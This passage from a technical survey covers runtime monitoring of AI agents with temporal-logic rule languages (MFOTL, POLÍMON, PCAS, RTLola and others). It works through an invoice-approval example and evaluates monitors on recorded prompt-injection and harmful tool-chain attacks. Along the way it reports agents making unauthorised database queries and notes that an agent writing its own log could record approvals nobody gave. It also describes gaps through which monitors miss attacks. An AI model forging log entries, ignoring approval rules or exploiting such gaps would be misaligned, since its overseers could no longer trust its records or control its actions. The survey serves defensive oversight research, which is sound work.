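An organisation that monitors its agents will probably have many policies. If each has its own monitor, the time and memory they need add up. Ulus's test used ten Timescales rules with three window lengths each, which makes 30 rules. MonPoly's times for all 30 total 203 seconds per million steps, or about 0.2 milliseconds per step.

Policies often have parts in common. For example, one policy may require a valid approval for every payment, and another may require a valid approval and a second signature for payments abroad. *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (Demir and Ulus, 2026) presents LoomRV, a monitor that finds identical parts in different formulas and evaluates each part only once per step, while still giving a separate verdict for each policy.

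They timed 30 Timescales rules together on a trace of a million steps:

| Set-up | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 30 separate Reelay monitors | 9.34 |
| one Reelay monitor, with the rules joined by "and" | 6.38 |
| 30 separate LoomRV monitors | 4.42 |
| one LoomRV monitor for all 30 rules | 0.80 |

Joining the rules with "and" produces only one verdict, so a violation report doesn't show which policy the agent broke.

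Much of LoomRV's gain comes from reading the log once instead of 30 times. Demir and Ulus tested this with sets of ten formulas. In one set, merging identical parts reduced the number of parts by only 23 per cent, but the combined monitor was still 3.2 times as fast as ten separate ones. With a log format that takes less time to read, it was only 1.5 times as fast. In another set, merging removed 75 per cent of the parts, and the combined monitor was 5.3 times as fast with the first format and 3.1 times as fast with the second.

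LoomRV merges parts of policies only if their time windows are also identical. If one policy accepts approvals up to 24 hours old and another accepts them up to 48 hours old, LoomRV evaluates the two parts separately. An organisation can therefore reduce monitoring work by using the same time limits in related policies.

LoomRV reserves all its memory at the start, and the amount doesn't depend on the length of the trace. It is at most proportional to the number of distinct parts multiplied by the longest time limit. Like Reelay's networks, LoomRV handles only past-time rules without variables. An MFOTL monitor could share whole tables of approvals between policies in the same way, but these measurements don't show how much that would save.

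### Splitting the trace between monitors

Schneider, Basin and colleagues write in *Scalable Online First-Order Monitoring* that existing first-order monitors can process at most a few thousand events per second. One agent is unlikely to produce that many, but a company may apply the same policy to thousands of agents.

One solution is to split the trace by the data in its events and run several monitors in parallel. The invoice policy only compares events with the same payee, so one monitor could receive all events about Acme and another all events about Birch. Each keeps its own table of approvals, and together they report the same violations as a single monitor. If a policy concerns only one agent's actions at a time, the company can run one monitor per agent.

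Other policies are harder to split. For the Chinese Wall, each monitor could handle a different group of consultants, but every monitor would need a copy of the list of competitors. Schneider and colleagues reduce this duplication with database methods that use hash functions to decide where to send each event. Some rules can't be split this way. Separate monitors can check a spending cap for each payee, but not a cap on the company's total spending, because each monitor would receive only some of the payments.

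Uneven data also limits the gain. If half of all events concern Acme, the monitor for Acme does half the work, however many other monitors there are. The balance can also change quickly during a run. Schneider, Basin and colleagues developed a monitor that changes the split as it runs (*Adaptive Online First-Order Monitoring*). When it moves a payee from one monitor to another, it must also move the stored state, such as that payee's approvals from the last 24 hours. Otherwise, the new monitor would report valid payments as violations.

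The program that splits the trace can become too slow. *Scalable Online Monitoring of Distributed Systems* (2020) addresses this by splitting several incoming streams in parallel, which significantly reduced the longest delays in tests where splitting was the bottleneck.

Splitting also works for stored logs. *Scalable Offline Monitoring* (2014) describes a check of 0.4 terabytes of logs, with several billion entries recorded over two years. The policies covered changes to system configurations and access to sensitive resources. With 1,000 machines working in parallel, the check took a few hours.

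## What happens when events are missing, late or out of order?

An MFOTL formula is true or false of a complete trace whose events are in the right order. Real logs often don't meet these conditions, because a logging service crashes, a file gets corrupted, or a slow network delivers messages in the wrong order.

### Missing and late records

If the approval at hour 0 is missing, the monitor reports the legitimate payment to Acme at hour 10 as a violation, and if the revocation at hour 33 is missing, it accepts the bad payment to Birch. In general, losing an event that a policy requires can cause a false alarm, and losing one that it forbids can hide a violation.

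A late record can cause both errors. Suppose the approval for Acme takes 11 hours to reach the log, and the log stamps it with its arrival time. The monitor reports the legitimate payment at hour 10, because the approval seems to come after it. It also accepts the payment at hour 30, because the approval appears to be 19 hours old instead of 30.

Keeping the original timestamp avoids this, but the record then arrives out of order, and VeriMon's proof, for instance, assumes that timestamps never decrease. A program can hold events and sort them by timestamp before passing them to the monitor, but this delays every verdict and fails if a record arrives after the holding period.

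### A third truth value

If a monitor can determine where its record has gaps, it can use a third truth value, "unknown". The usual rules for combining the three values come from the logician Stephen Kleene. Fitting, who generalised Kleene's logic, orders the values from lowest to highest as false, unknown, true. "And" takes the lower of two values and "or" takes the higher. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves unknown unchanged.

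| φ | ψ | φ ∧ ψ | φ ∨ ψ | φ → ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | unknown | unknown | true | unknown |
| false | unknown | false | unknown | true |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Temporal operators follow the same rules, because "once" is in effect a long "or" over the time-points in its window. "Since" also uses "and", because its left side must hold at every time-point after the one where its right side held, up to the current one.

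Suppose that the system that records approvals and revocations is down from hour 13 to hour 20, while the record of payments stays complete. During the gap, approve(p, a) and revoke(p, a) are unknown for every payee and amount. The invoice policy then gives three different results:

| Payment | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acme, 500, hour 10 | satisfied | everything relevant happened before the gap |
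| Acme, 500, hour 30 | unknown | a manager may have approved it again during the gap |
| Birch, 900, hour 35 | violated | the revocation at hour 33 cancels any approval in the gap too |

If the agent had paid Birch at hour 25, that verdict would also have been unknown, because the gap might contain a revocation.

Under Kleene's rules, if φ is unknown, "φ or not φ" is also unknown, even though it is true whichever value φ has. A monitor that follows these rules can therefore leave a verdict open when all the remaining possibilities give the same verdict.

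### Logs that disagree

Two logs of the same actions may conflict. The finance system might contain the revocation for Birch while the app that managers use does not. One solution in ordinary MFOTL is to give each log its own predicates and define a valid approval separately for each:

valid_fin(p, a) := ¬revoke_fin(p, a) S[0,24] approve_fin(p, a)

valid_app(p, a) := ¬revoke_app(p, a) S[0,24] approve_app(p, a)

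A strict policy requires an approval in both logs for each payment, and a lenient one requires an approval in either. An approval's timestamps in the two logs don't have to match exactly, because each definition looks back through its own log.

The strict policy fails when one log has an outage, because ordinary MFOTL treats a log that was switched off like a working log with no approval in it. The monitor would soon report every payment. With three truth values, that log's part of the formula becomes unknown during the outage. The policy's author can then write a more exact rule, such as one that relies on the other log during an outage but reports a violation if two working logs conflict.

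If a rule tests whether something is unknown, its verdict can change when the missing record arrives, because the answer is then known. Kleene's "and", "or" and "not" avoid this problem because replacing an unknown input with true or false may settle an unknown result but never changes a result that was already true or false.

### Giving verdicts before a gap closes

*POLÍMON* (Klaedtke, 2024) uses this property in a monitor that accepts events in any order. Each event has a timestamp, the name of the component that sent it, and a sequence number. If the monitor has received events 3 and 5 from a component but not event 4, there is a gap between them.

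Klaedtke's example is a rule that anyone who issues a ticket must wait more than 100 milliseconds before issuing another. Event 4 arrives last. The rows below are in order of arrival, with times in milliseconds after the first ticket:

| Event | Time | Issued by | Verdicts after this arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Alice | none |
| 2 | 92 | Bob | none |
| 3 | 155 | Charlie | satisfied at 0 |
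| 5 | 180 | Bob | violated at 92 |
| 6 | 503 | Charlie | satisfied at 180 |
| 4 | 167 | Charlie | satisfied at 167, violated at 155 |

When event 5 arrives, POLÍMON reports Bob at once, because his tickets are 88 milliseconds apart and nothing in event 4 could change that. It gives no verdict on Charlie's ticket at 155, because event 4, which is still missing, might be another ticket from Charlie. Event 4 does turn out to be his, 12 milliseconds after that ticket, so a monitor that ignored the missing event would have cleared him incorrectly.

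POLÍMON keeps a graph with a truth value for each part of the formula at each known time and in each gap. The graph starts with a single gap that covers all time. An event splits the gap it falls into, and any new true or false values pass from the smaller parts of the formula to the larger ones. When the whole formula gets a value at some time, POLÍMON outputs the verdict.

POLÍMON also represents the future as a gap in this graph. When a receipt arrives, it can therefore decide whether the payment meets the receipt rule, whereas MonPoly waits for the 48-hour window to close.

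If a message is lost for good, the gap in the sequence numbers never closes, and verdicts that depend on the message remain unresolved. POLÍMON can instead use watermarks, which are control messages that close gaps up to a certain time. A watermark sent too early can lead to a wrong verdict, because an event from a period that the monitor has treated as complete may still arrive.

POLÍMON also assumes that the components are known in advance and never send false events. The second assumption is doubtful if an AI agent writes its own log, since the agent could record an approval that nobody gave.

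### Data values and cost

POLÍMON's language is MTL with a "freeze" quantifier, which copies values from the current event into variables. In its notation, the invoice policy might read:

```
FREEZE p[payee], a[amount].
  pay(p, a) IMPLIES ((NOT revoke(p, a)) SINCE[0,24h] approve(p, a))
```

The freeze quantifier is weaker than MFOTL's quantifiers because its variables can only take values from particular events. The core language also has no sums, so it can't express a spending cap. However, it handles gaps well. During an outage, approve(p, a) is unknown for infinitely many pairs, too many to store in a table, but the monitor only has to check the pair it copied from the payment.

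The underlying method comes from *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017), whose prototype processed hundreds of events per second. According to *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019), freezing seems to be enough for many applications because a data value often appears only once in an event. Combining full first-order quantifiers with partial knowledge seems to require restrictions.

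Klaedtke found that, for rules without data, POLÍMON's speed was competitive with MonPoly's on ordered traces, and that disorder added little to the running time. Rules with data took longer to check. In a test with 200 out-of-order events per second, the monitor's main stage took about 1 millisecond for most events, compared with less than 10 microseconds for a rule without data. MonPoly was generally much faster on the rules with data, but it received the events in order. For two of the four rules with data, disorder greatly increased POLÍMON's running time and memory use.

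All of these streams were synthetic. A millisecond per event would still be fast enough for a handful of agents, but a monitor for thousands would reach its limit sooner, especially with complex rules.

### When several agents act at once

POLÍMON can restore the order of late messages, but it requires every event to have a unique timestamp, so that all events fall in a single order. Klaedtke calls this a strong requirement for distributed systems, where some events have no meaningful order. If two agents each take ten actions without communicating, there are 184,756 ways to merge their actions into one sequence. A monitor that considered every possible order would soon have too many to check. Klaedtke therefore relies on synchronised clocks, which he considers adequate unless events occur within a few microseconds of each other.

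Even a correctly ordered log may not show which event influenced which. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) make this argument against linear logs in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, and they name MFOTL as a logic that depends on such logs. Suppose one agent reads emails and another makes payments. The first opens a stranger's email at hour 40, and the second pays Cedar at hour 41. The payment is suspicious if the first agent passed the email's contents to the second, and probably harmless if the two had no contact. A merged log of their tool calls is identical in both cases.

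The argument is much stronger for rules about where information came from, such as "no payment may depend on a stranger's email", than for the invoice policy. Under that policy, a manager's approval is valid whether or not it influenced the paying agent, so the monitor only needs to establish that the approval exists and came before the payment.

### A graph of influences

Palumbo and colleagues built a system called PCAS, which records events in a dependency graph. The graph's nodes are messages, tool calls and tool results, and an edge from x to y means y depends on x. When an agent proposes an action, PCAS usually links it to the latest message in that agent's conversation. It then follows the edges backwards to collect everything the action depends on, including events from other agents, and checks the rules against this history. If the rules forbid the action, PCAS blocks it and sends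 the agent an explanation.

The rules are in a language based on Datalog, a database query language that allows recursion. In the following two rules, ":-" means "if":

```
Depends(y, x) :- Edge(x, y)
Depends(y, x) :- Depends(y, z), Edge(x, z)
```

The first covers direct influence. The second extends it one step at a time, so together they cover chains of any length. A policy can then forbid an email to an outsider if the email depends on both an untrusted file and a sensitive one.

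Palumbo and colleagues compared PCAS with agents that had only written rules in their prompts:

| Test | Result measured | Rules in the prompt | PCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| planted instruction to leak secret files | successful attacks | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 with each of three set-ups |
| airline and retail customer service | tasks passed | 43 of 90 | 84 of 90 |
| drug-safety research by five agents | runs with no unauthorised query | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

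In the drug-safety test, agents needed approval before querying a US Food and Drug Administration database. When the rules were only in the prompt, the agents made 42 queries without approval. PCAS blocked such queries until the agents obtained approval, which increased the average running time from 66 to 102 seconds.

The customer-service test used six tasks from a public benchmark, τ²-bench, and three models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers chose each task to provoke a particular kind of violation, so the rise from 48 to 93 per cent probably overstates the gain on ordinary tasks. They attribute the six remaining failures, all by GPT-5.2, to poor reasoning rather than broken rules. But on the flight-booking task, GPT-5.2 passed four of five runs with the written policy in its prompt and only two of five with PCAS, where the prompt omitted the policy. That omission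 may have hurt, but five runs are too few to tell.

These results are good evidence that blocking forbidden actions works better than asking a model to follow rules, but weak evidence for the claim about linear logs, because Palumbo and colleagues did not test PCAS against a monitor that reads a linear log. The first two tests each involved a single agent acting for a user. The third had five agents, but its rule required approval within the querying agent's own session, so it didn't test whether PCAS can trace influence from one agent to another.

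### Recording influence in the trace

MFOTL can express the drug-safety rule's approval requirement if each event has its session s as an argument:

□ ∀s. (query(s) → ◆ approve(s))

Other causal links can be arguments too. If every event has an identifier and the log contains edge(m, n) whenever event n depends directly on event m, this formula finds payments that depend directly on an untrusted message:

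pay(n, p, a) ∧ ∃m. (edge(m, n) ∧ ◆ untrusted(m))

The identifiers also help when clocks disagree. If a payment includes the identifier of its approval, the approval must have come first, whatever the timestamps are.

This works for chains of a fixed length. The formula needs another variable and another edge for each extra step, and no formula of plain MFOTL covers chains of every length. The instrumentation can handle chains of any length by working out each event's full history and logging every indirect link as well, but a single chain of 1,000 events then has 499,500 links. It can log less by instead marking each event that has untrusted material anywhere in its history. The formula is then short, but the code that spreads the marks does the difficult part of the check, and someone must audit it.

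A harder problem for both approaches is deciding what counts as an influence. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording evidence about multi-agent systems, points out that every piece of text in a shared context may have affected every later action. Recording all these links makes the graph too large to handle. The agent can be asked what influenced it, but its answer may be wrong. *HANSARD* stores such explanations but doesn't infer causal links from them.

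PCAS treats the agent's conversation so far as an influence on its next action. Once an agent has read both an untrusted file and a sensitive one, the rule about such files therefore bars it from emailing outsiders for the rest of that conversation, even about something unrelated. Palumbo and colleagues report no false alarms in this test, but the only harmless task was an email to a colleague, which the rule always allows.

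One agent can also influence another without the instrumentation recording it, for instance if the first agent's own code writes a file that the second agent's code reads. Neither the graph nor an MFOTL trace then contains a link between the two agents.

PCAS also has no built-in time windows. A rule can compare the timestamps of a payment and its approval, but Palumbo and colleagues say that limits over a moving window, such as three refunds per customer per day, require inefficient and error-prone manual bookkeeping.

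## What do simpler and richer languages gain and lose?

Unlike MFOTL, PCAS can follow a chain of influences of any length, but it lacks MFOTL's built-in time windows. Choosing any other rule language also involves a tradeoff, which the invoice policy illustrates.

### Leaving out the data or the window

Here are the closest versions of the policy in four logics, with their verdicts on the three payments:

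| Logic | Policy for each payment | Acme, hour 10 | Acme, hour 30 | Birch, hour 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | ¬revoke S approve | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| MTL | ¬revoke S[0,24] approve | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| first-order LTL | ¬revoke(p, a) S approve(p, a) | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| MFOTL | ¬revoke(p, a) S[0,24] approve(p, a) | satisfied | violated | violated |

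In the LTL and MTL rows, *approve* is true whenever a manager approves anything. MTL's 24-hour window therefore doesn't catch the payment to Acme at hour 30, because the approval for Birch at hour 12 satisfies the rule. In first-order LTL, Birch's approval doesn't count, but Acme's own approval does, even though it is 30 hours old. The monitor needs both the window and the variables to catch this payment.

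The correct LTL and MTL verdicts on Birch are partly luck. Suppose a manager approves 200 for Cedar at hour 32 and the agent pays Cedar at hour 34. In these formulas, Birch's revocation at hour 33 cancels every earlier approval, including Cedar's, so the monitor reports the legitimate payment as a violation.

A separate MTL formula for each payee and amount would express the rule exactly. But 300 suppliers and whole-dollar amounts up to 10,000 would require 3 million formulas, and each new supplier would add 10,000 more. *Symbolic Monitoring against Specifications Parametric in Time and Data* (2019) argues that expressive power has little practical use if it depends on an elaborate encoding like this.

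Even a first-order monitor may restrict what a rule can do with its variables. DejaVu's decision diagrams are good at testing whether two values are equal but not whether one is smaller than the other, so DejaVu suits rules about payee names better than rules about amounts.

Richer logics also make it harder to check the rules themselves. A company may want to know in advance whether its policies contradict each other, like the 48-hour payment deadline and the 72-hour cooling-off period. *SoK: Timestamps Are Not a Time Model* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of temporal reasoning in intrusion detection, lists how hard it is to decide whether any trace satisfies a formula. For LTL, the problem is PSPACE-complete. For MTL with whole-number timestamps, it is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. With real-valued timestamps, it is undecidable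 (no algorithm solves every case) unless the logic bans windows that contain a single instant, such as "exactly 24 hours ago". For first-order temporal logic, it is undecidable in general, as Vegliach's argument from Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows.

### Naming a clock

Timed propositional temporal logic (TPTL) has clocks that a formula can start at one event and read at a later one. Suppose every approval must lead to a payment and then a receipt, and the receipt must arrive within 48 hours of the approval:

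□(approve → x. ◇(pay ∧ ◇(receipt ∧ x ≤ 48)))

The "x." starts clock x at the approval. In MTL, the window for the receipt would start at the payment instead. Two 24-hour windows would reject a payment made 30 hours after the approval with a receipt 5 hours later, although the total is only 35 hours. Two 48-hour windows would accept a receipt as late as 96 hours after the approval.

If timestamps are whole hours, an MTL formula can list a separate case for each k from 0 to 48, in which payment comes after exactly k hours and a receipt within another 48 − k hours. That makes 49 cases, or 172,801 if the log uses seconds. If timestamps are real-valued, MTL with only future operators has no equivalent formula.

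MFOTL can express this rule by storing timestamps in variables, using the built-in predicate ts:

□ ∀p. ∀a. (approve(p, a) → ∃t. ∃u. (ts(t) ∧ u ≤ t + 48 ∧ ◇[0,48] (pay(p, a) ∧ ◇[0,48] (receipt(p, a) ∧ ts(u)))))

Here t is the time of the approval and u is the time of the receipt. The formula is exact, but harder to read than the version with a clock.

In all these logics, someone has to choose the time limit. *Symbolic Monitoring against Specifications Parametric in Time and Data* presents SyMon, a monitor that accepts an unknown limit and computes which values would lead to a violation. For the payment to Acme at hour 30, SyMon would return every limit below 30 hours. This could help a company choose a limit from old logs, but the policy's author has to draw an automaton instead of writing a formula.

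### Measuring the distance to a violation

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes numeric signals, such as a drone's height over time. Besides a true or false verdict, an STL monitor can compute a robustness value, which measures by how much the signal satisfies the rule (if positive) or violates it (if negative).

Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, give the usual calculation. The value of "x is less than y" is y − x. "Not" reverses the sign, "or" takes the larger of two values and "and" takes the smaller. "Always" takes the lowest value over time. Applied to the cap of 900 per payee in 24 hours, this gives:

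| Hour | Paid to Acme in the last 24 hours | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 900 |
| 10 | 500 | 400 |
| 12 | 500 | 400 |
| 30 | 1,000 | −100 |
| 33 | 1,000 | −100 |
| 35 | 500 | 400 |

The value for the whole trace is −100. A company could use such values to warn staff when the margin falls below 50, or to deal with the largest violations first. However, STL doesn't add up payments or separate them by payee, so another program must supply each payee's running total as a signal.

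Chalupa and colleagues warn against combining different units. Suppose a payment is acceptable if the total is under the cap or the approval is less than 24 hours old. For Acme at hour 30, the first condition scores −100 dollars and the second −6 hours, so "or" returns the larger value, −6. If the log measures time in minutes, the second score becomes −360 and "or" returns −100. Dividing each score by its limit avoids this because both become fractions of their limits.

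Chalupa and colleagues use a richer language, signal first-order logic, with variables for times and signal values. One of their rules requires a signal to settle after a disturbance: within 10 time units, it must enter a band of ±0.5 around some value, not fixed in advance, and stay there for 8 units. In their example, the signal varies by 1.25 even over its steadiest 8 units. A band around the midpoint of that stretch would need to be ±0.625, so the robustness is 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125. The drawback of the richer language is that rules that depend on an unlimited future generally can't be monitored efficiently online. Their monitor handles past-time rules, plus rules with a bounded future that it can rewrite as past-time ones.

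Numerical distance means little for most of the invoice policy. An approval for 499 does not count as an approval for 500, and a payment to the wrong account is wrong however similar the account numbers are.

### Computing with streams

In a stream language, a rule is a set of equations that compute output streams from input streams. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) introduces RTLola, a real-time extension of the earlier language Lola, and names TeSSLa as a similar approach. Output streams can contain averages, counts or the results of almost any other calculation, and a trigger raises an alarm when a condition on them holds.

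Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Kohn (2026), in *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams*, add streams with parameters to RTLola. In their notation, the spending cap might be:

```
input payee: String
input amount: Float

output paid(p)
  spawn with payee
  eval when p = payee with amount

trigger(p)
  spawn with payee
  eval @1Hz when paid(p).aggregate(over: 24h, using: sum) > 900.0
    with "Over the cap"
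```

The monitor creates a separate copy of the stream, called an instance, for each payee. Once a second, it adds up the payments from the last 24 hours in each instance. Because a stream is a sequence, it keeps equal payments separate, while the simplest MFOTL version of this rule merges them.

Joins are harder to express than lookups in the language of Baumeister and colleagues, because every access to a stream must specify which instance it refers to. The invoice policy only needs a lookup, since each payment supplies the payee and amount of the approval to look for. Under the Chinese Wall rule, when a consultant opens a company's files, the monitor must check whether the consultant has ever opened a competitor's files. The language has no way to refer to "any instance whose company is a competitor". A policy writer could store the companies in a list and write code to search it, whereas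 in MFOTL a join does the search automatically.

RTLola's designers prioritized predictable memory use. According to *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), RTLola rejects any specification that would need unlimited memory, so the user has to write an approximation instead. Parameterized streams can still create an unlimited number of instances, so the specification should also state when to close them. In a drone example by Baumeister and colleagues, the monitor deletes the stream for another aircraft once that aircraft is far enough away.

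References to later values complicate the memory calculation. *Two Ways to See the Future* (2026) adds them to RTLola and shows that a specification may need unlimited memory even if none of its streams depends on itself. A stream that uses another stream's next value has to wait for that value, however long it takes to arrive.

Stream specifications can also fail while they run, for instance by reading a value that doesn't exist yet. Baumeister and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always determine whether this will happen. Their type checker accepts only specifications it can show are safe, so it must reject some that would have run correctly.

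### Chains of any length

Suppose Dana, the finance director, can delegate the power to approve payments, and anyone who receives it can pass it on. An approval by m is valid only if a chain of delegations leads from Dana to m. Any single MFOTL formula can follow these chains only up to a fixed length, because MFOTL lacks transitive closure, an operation that connects two people if a chain of any length joins them.

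*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) sketches a proof that MFOTL cannot express a similar rule about military medical records. Under this rule, a record must never be on a computer from which open channels lead to an unauthorised partner's system. The network at each time-point is a finite graph, and by a standard result, no first-order formula defines reachability for finite graphs of every size. MFOTL's temporal operators refer to other time-points but add no way to follow links within one.

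They concede that this has "little practical bite" when the graph is small and known, because a formula can list every possible path. The list becomes outdated if a channel opens during the run, which is how their example attack works. A formula that reads the current links and follows them up to a fixed length avoids this problem. In a company with 30 people, no chain needs more than 29 links. Whoever writes the formula can also build up the length by doubling. Two chains of at most one link make a chain of at most two, two of those make at most four, and five doublings cover 32 links. *Efficient Runtime Monitoring with Metric Temporal Logic* (2013) explicitly expanded recursive rules to track chains of calls on Android.

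Timestamps can also limit the length of a chain. Heinzl and Nissl examine a rule about a downloaded program that starts another program, which starts another, and so on, until one of them sends out data. Each start must be later than the one before, and everything must happen within 72 hours of the download. With timestamps in whole seconds, such a chain has at most 259,200 starts, so a very large MFOTL formula could cover them all. Heinzl and Nissl therefore claim only that MFOTL can't express this rule directly.

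Datalog, the kind of language PCAS uses, needs only two rules for the delegations:

```
Authorised(Dana)
Authorised(y) :- Authorised(x), Delegates(x, y)
```

If Dana delegates to Ann, Ann to Ben and Ben to Carol, the program starts with Dana and adds one person in each round. It stops when a round adds nobody, which always happens eventually because plain Datalog never creates new names. For a fixed set of rules, the running time is at most polynomial in the number of facts.

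A later version of VeriMon allows recursive definitions in MFOTL, but each definition may refer to itself only at strictly earlier time-points:

authorised(n) := appoint(n) ∨ ∃m. (delegate(m, n) ∧ ◆(0,∞) authorised(m))

Here appoint(Dana) starts the chain, and delegate(m, n) records that m delegates to n. If Dana delegates to Ann at hour 1 and Ann delegates to Ben at hour 2, Ben is authorised. He is not authorised if both delegations have the same timestamp, or if Ann delegates to him at hour 1 and receives her own power at hour 2. The Datalog rules authorise him in all three cases. The company has to decide whether people can pass on a power before they have it.

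Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues instead take their reachability operator from STREL, a logic for networks that change over time. STREL's operator follows only links that exist at the same time-point, which is the opposite of the restriction on VeriMon's recursion. If a link from A to B exists only at hour 1 and a link from B to C only at hour 2, information can travel from A to C, but the operator does not find this path.

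In any language, a rule that sets a deadline for a whole chain of delegations must carry the original delegation along the chain and measure the deadline from it. For example, if Dana's delegation expires after 72 hours for everyone in the chain, giving each link its own 72-hour window would wrongly allow links at hours 70 and 140.

DatalogMTL has both recursion and metric time windows, but this combination makes queries hard to answer. *Querying Log Data with Metric Temporal Logic (Technical Report)* (2017) shows that answering them is EXPSPACE-complete in the combined size of the rules and data. The problem becomes undecidable if rules are allowed to conclude that something happens at an unspecified moment in a window. Recursion through time can also produce new facts forever, as with the rule "if a report is due today, another is due in a week". *Practical Reasoning in DatalogMTL* (2024)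 notes that such recursion is effectively ruled out in the versions of the language where the simplest reasoning method always finishes.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022) combine that method with automata in a practical tool, *MeTeoR*, and report reasoning over tens of millions of timed facts. But Heinzl and Nissl point out that guaranteeing that the reasoning finishes doesn't limit how much memory a monitor needs or how far it falls behind a live stream.

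### Rules about several runs

Suppose the agent knows the company's bank balance and must not reveal it to suppliers, even indirectly. In one run, the balance is low and the agent emails a supplier an offer to pay in 30 days. In another, the balance is high and the agent offers to pay today. If the runs are otherwise identical, the supplier can infer from the offer whether the balance is low or high, although neither email mentions it.

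No rule that is checked on each run separately can express this requirement. An agent that always offers 30 days reveals nothing about the balance, and neither does one that always offers to pay today, so the rule must accept either offer with either balance. It therefore also accepts every run of the agent that leaks the balance.

Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties. Languages such as HyperLTL add variables that range over whole runs, so a formula can require any two runs with the same public inputs to produce the same emails. However, satisfiability becomes undecidable even without data or time windows, and a monitor may have to store earlier runs to compare them with new ones.

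MFOTL can do part of this if one log contains all the runs and every event has a run identifier. A formula can then find two recorded runs with the same request and different offers, but it can't show that a leak is impossible, because the revealing pair may not have occurred yet. A language model's outputs also vary at random, so the difference between two offers may have nothing to do with the balance. To find out, someone would have to repeat the task many times with each balance and compare how often each offer appears.

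### Text and probabilities

A monitor can't interpret free text, so a separate classifier has to judge whether an email is threatening or misleading and add the result to the trace, for instance as harmful(m) for message m. The formula can then forbid sending m, but the monitor's verdict is only as reliable as the classifier.

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues represent this uncertainty with four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. In one of their scenarios, an aircraft's manifest lists ordinary cargo in its structured field but mentions ammunition in its free text. When the text check finds a possible problem, it can return only "presumably violated", and the operator decides whether that is enough to block the action. The check uses a fixed list of cue words, so its "presumably" verdicts have no measured error rate.

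MFOTL also has no way to combine probabilities. An event can carry a classifier's score as an argument, and a formula can compare that score with a threshold. But multiplying scores can give the wrong answer when they depend on the same evidence. Heinzl and Nissl give an example in which one security alert supports two suspicions. The alert is genuine with probability 0.9. If it is genuine, it indicates stolen credentials with probability 0.7 and, independently, an attacker moving between machines with probability 0.6. The two suspicions therefore have probabilities of 0.63 and 0.54. Multiplying these gives 0.34, which is too low because it counts the alert's 0.9 twice. The correct probability of both is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.378.

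A probabilistic language such as ProbLog counts the shared alert correctly. However, exact calculation in ProbLog is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the ways to make a logical formula true, and it can take exponential time. Someone also has to supply realistic probabilities, and a classifier's score is not necessarily a realistic probability.

### The languages side by side

In the table, "counting" means counting or adding up values without a limit fixed in the formula.

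| Language | Data in events | Time windows | Counting | Recursion | Numeric distance | Typical memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL, past-time | no | no | no | no | no | a few truth values |
| MTL | no | yes | no | no | no | grows with the window |
| TPTL | no | yes, with clocks | no | no | no | start times of clocks still in use |
| first-order LTL | yes | no | no | no | no | values seen so far |
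| MFOTL | yes | yes | with aggregations | only in VeriMon's extension | no | relevant values in the window, or all so far if there is none |
| STL | numeric signals | yes | no | no | yes | signal values in the window |
| RTLola | yes, but joins are hard | yes | yes | on a stream's own past values | if the author computes it | fixed for each stream instance |
| Datalog | yes | by comparing timestamps | not in the basic language | yes | no | all stored facts |
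| DatalogMTL | yes | yes | not in the basic language | yes | no | no general limit |

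## How well do these rules detect attacks in recorded agent runs?

Kekatos and colleagues tested MFOTL on agent runs recorded by other researchers. They turned each run into a trace, checked it with an unmodified copy of MonPoly, and compared the reported violations with the labels in the original data. Because no agent ran during the test, the results show how often MonPoly reports a rule violation in a recorded attack, but not how an agent would react if a monitor blocked it.

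### The recorded runs

AgentDojo has four suites of simulated tasks: banking, Slack messaging, travel booking and office work. In an attacked run, the user asks for something ordinary, such as paying a bill, and the agent reads data in which an attacker has planted an instruction. A program then inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes to check whether the attack succeeded (Debenedetti, Zhang et al., *AgentDojo*, 2024). The main test used 6,680 attacked runs and 123 benign runs by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The attack succeeded in 1,931 of the attacked runs.

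In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) used language models to generate 483 chains of two to six tool calls in which every call except the last looks harmless. In one chain, the last call deletes the only remaining copy of an important document. The attacker is the user. The collection has no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure how often a rule raises false alarms.

Yuan, He and colleagues (2024) collected 569 short records of agents at work for *R-Judge*, and human annotators labelled each one safe or unsafe. The replayed copy has 571 records.

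### From tool calls to events

The test used five generic rules, each of which requires an earlier approval for one type of risky action. The rule for destructive actions is:

□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

A script works out the type of each action from words in the tool's name:

| Type of action | Examples of words in the tool's name |
|---|---|
| destructive | delete, cancel, purge |
| removing a protection | disable, unlock, bypass |
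| financial | send_money, transfer, purchase |
| sending data out | send_email, share, upload |
| changing a device or setting | set_, execute, install |

Words such as "confirm" and "approve" mark a call as an approval. The script drops all the arguments, so an approval counts for every later action in the same run, regardless of what was approved.

STAC chain 395 is an attack, but MonPoly reports no violation. Its four calls are search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. The script ignores the first two and converts the others into an approval followed by a destructive action. The "approval" is only a call to a tool with "confirm" in its name. Even a real confirmation from the user would prove little here, because in STAC the user is the attacker.

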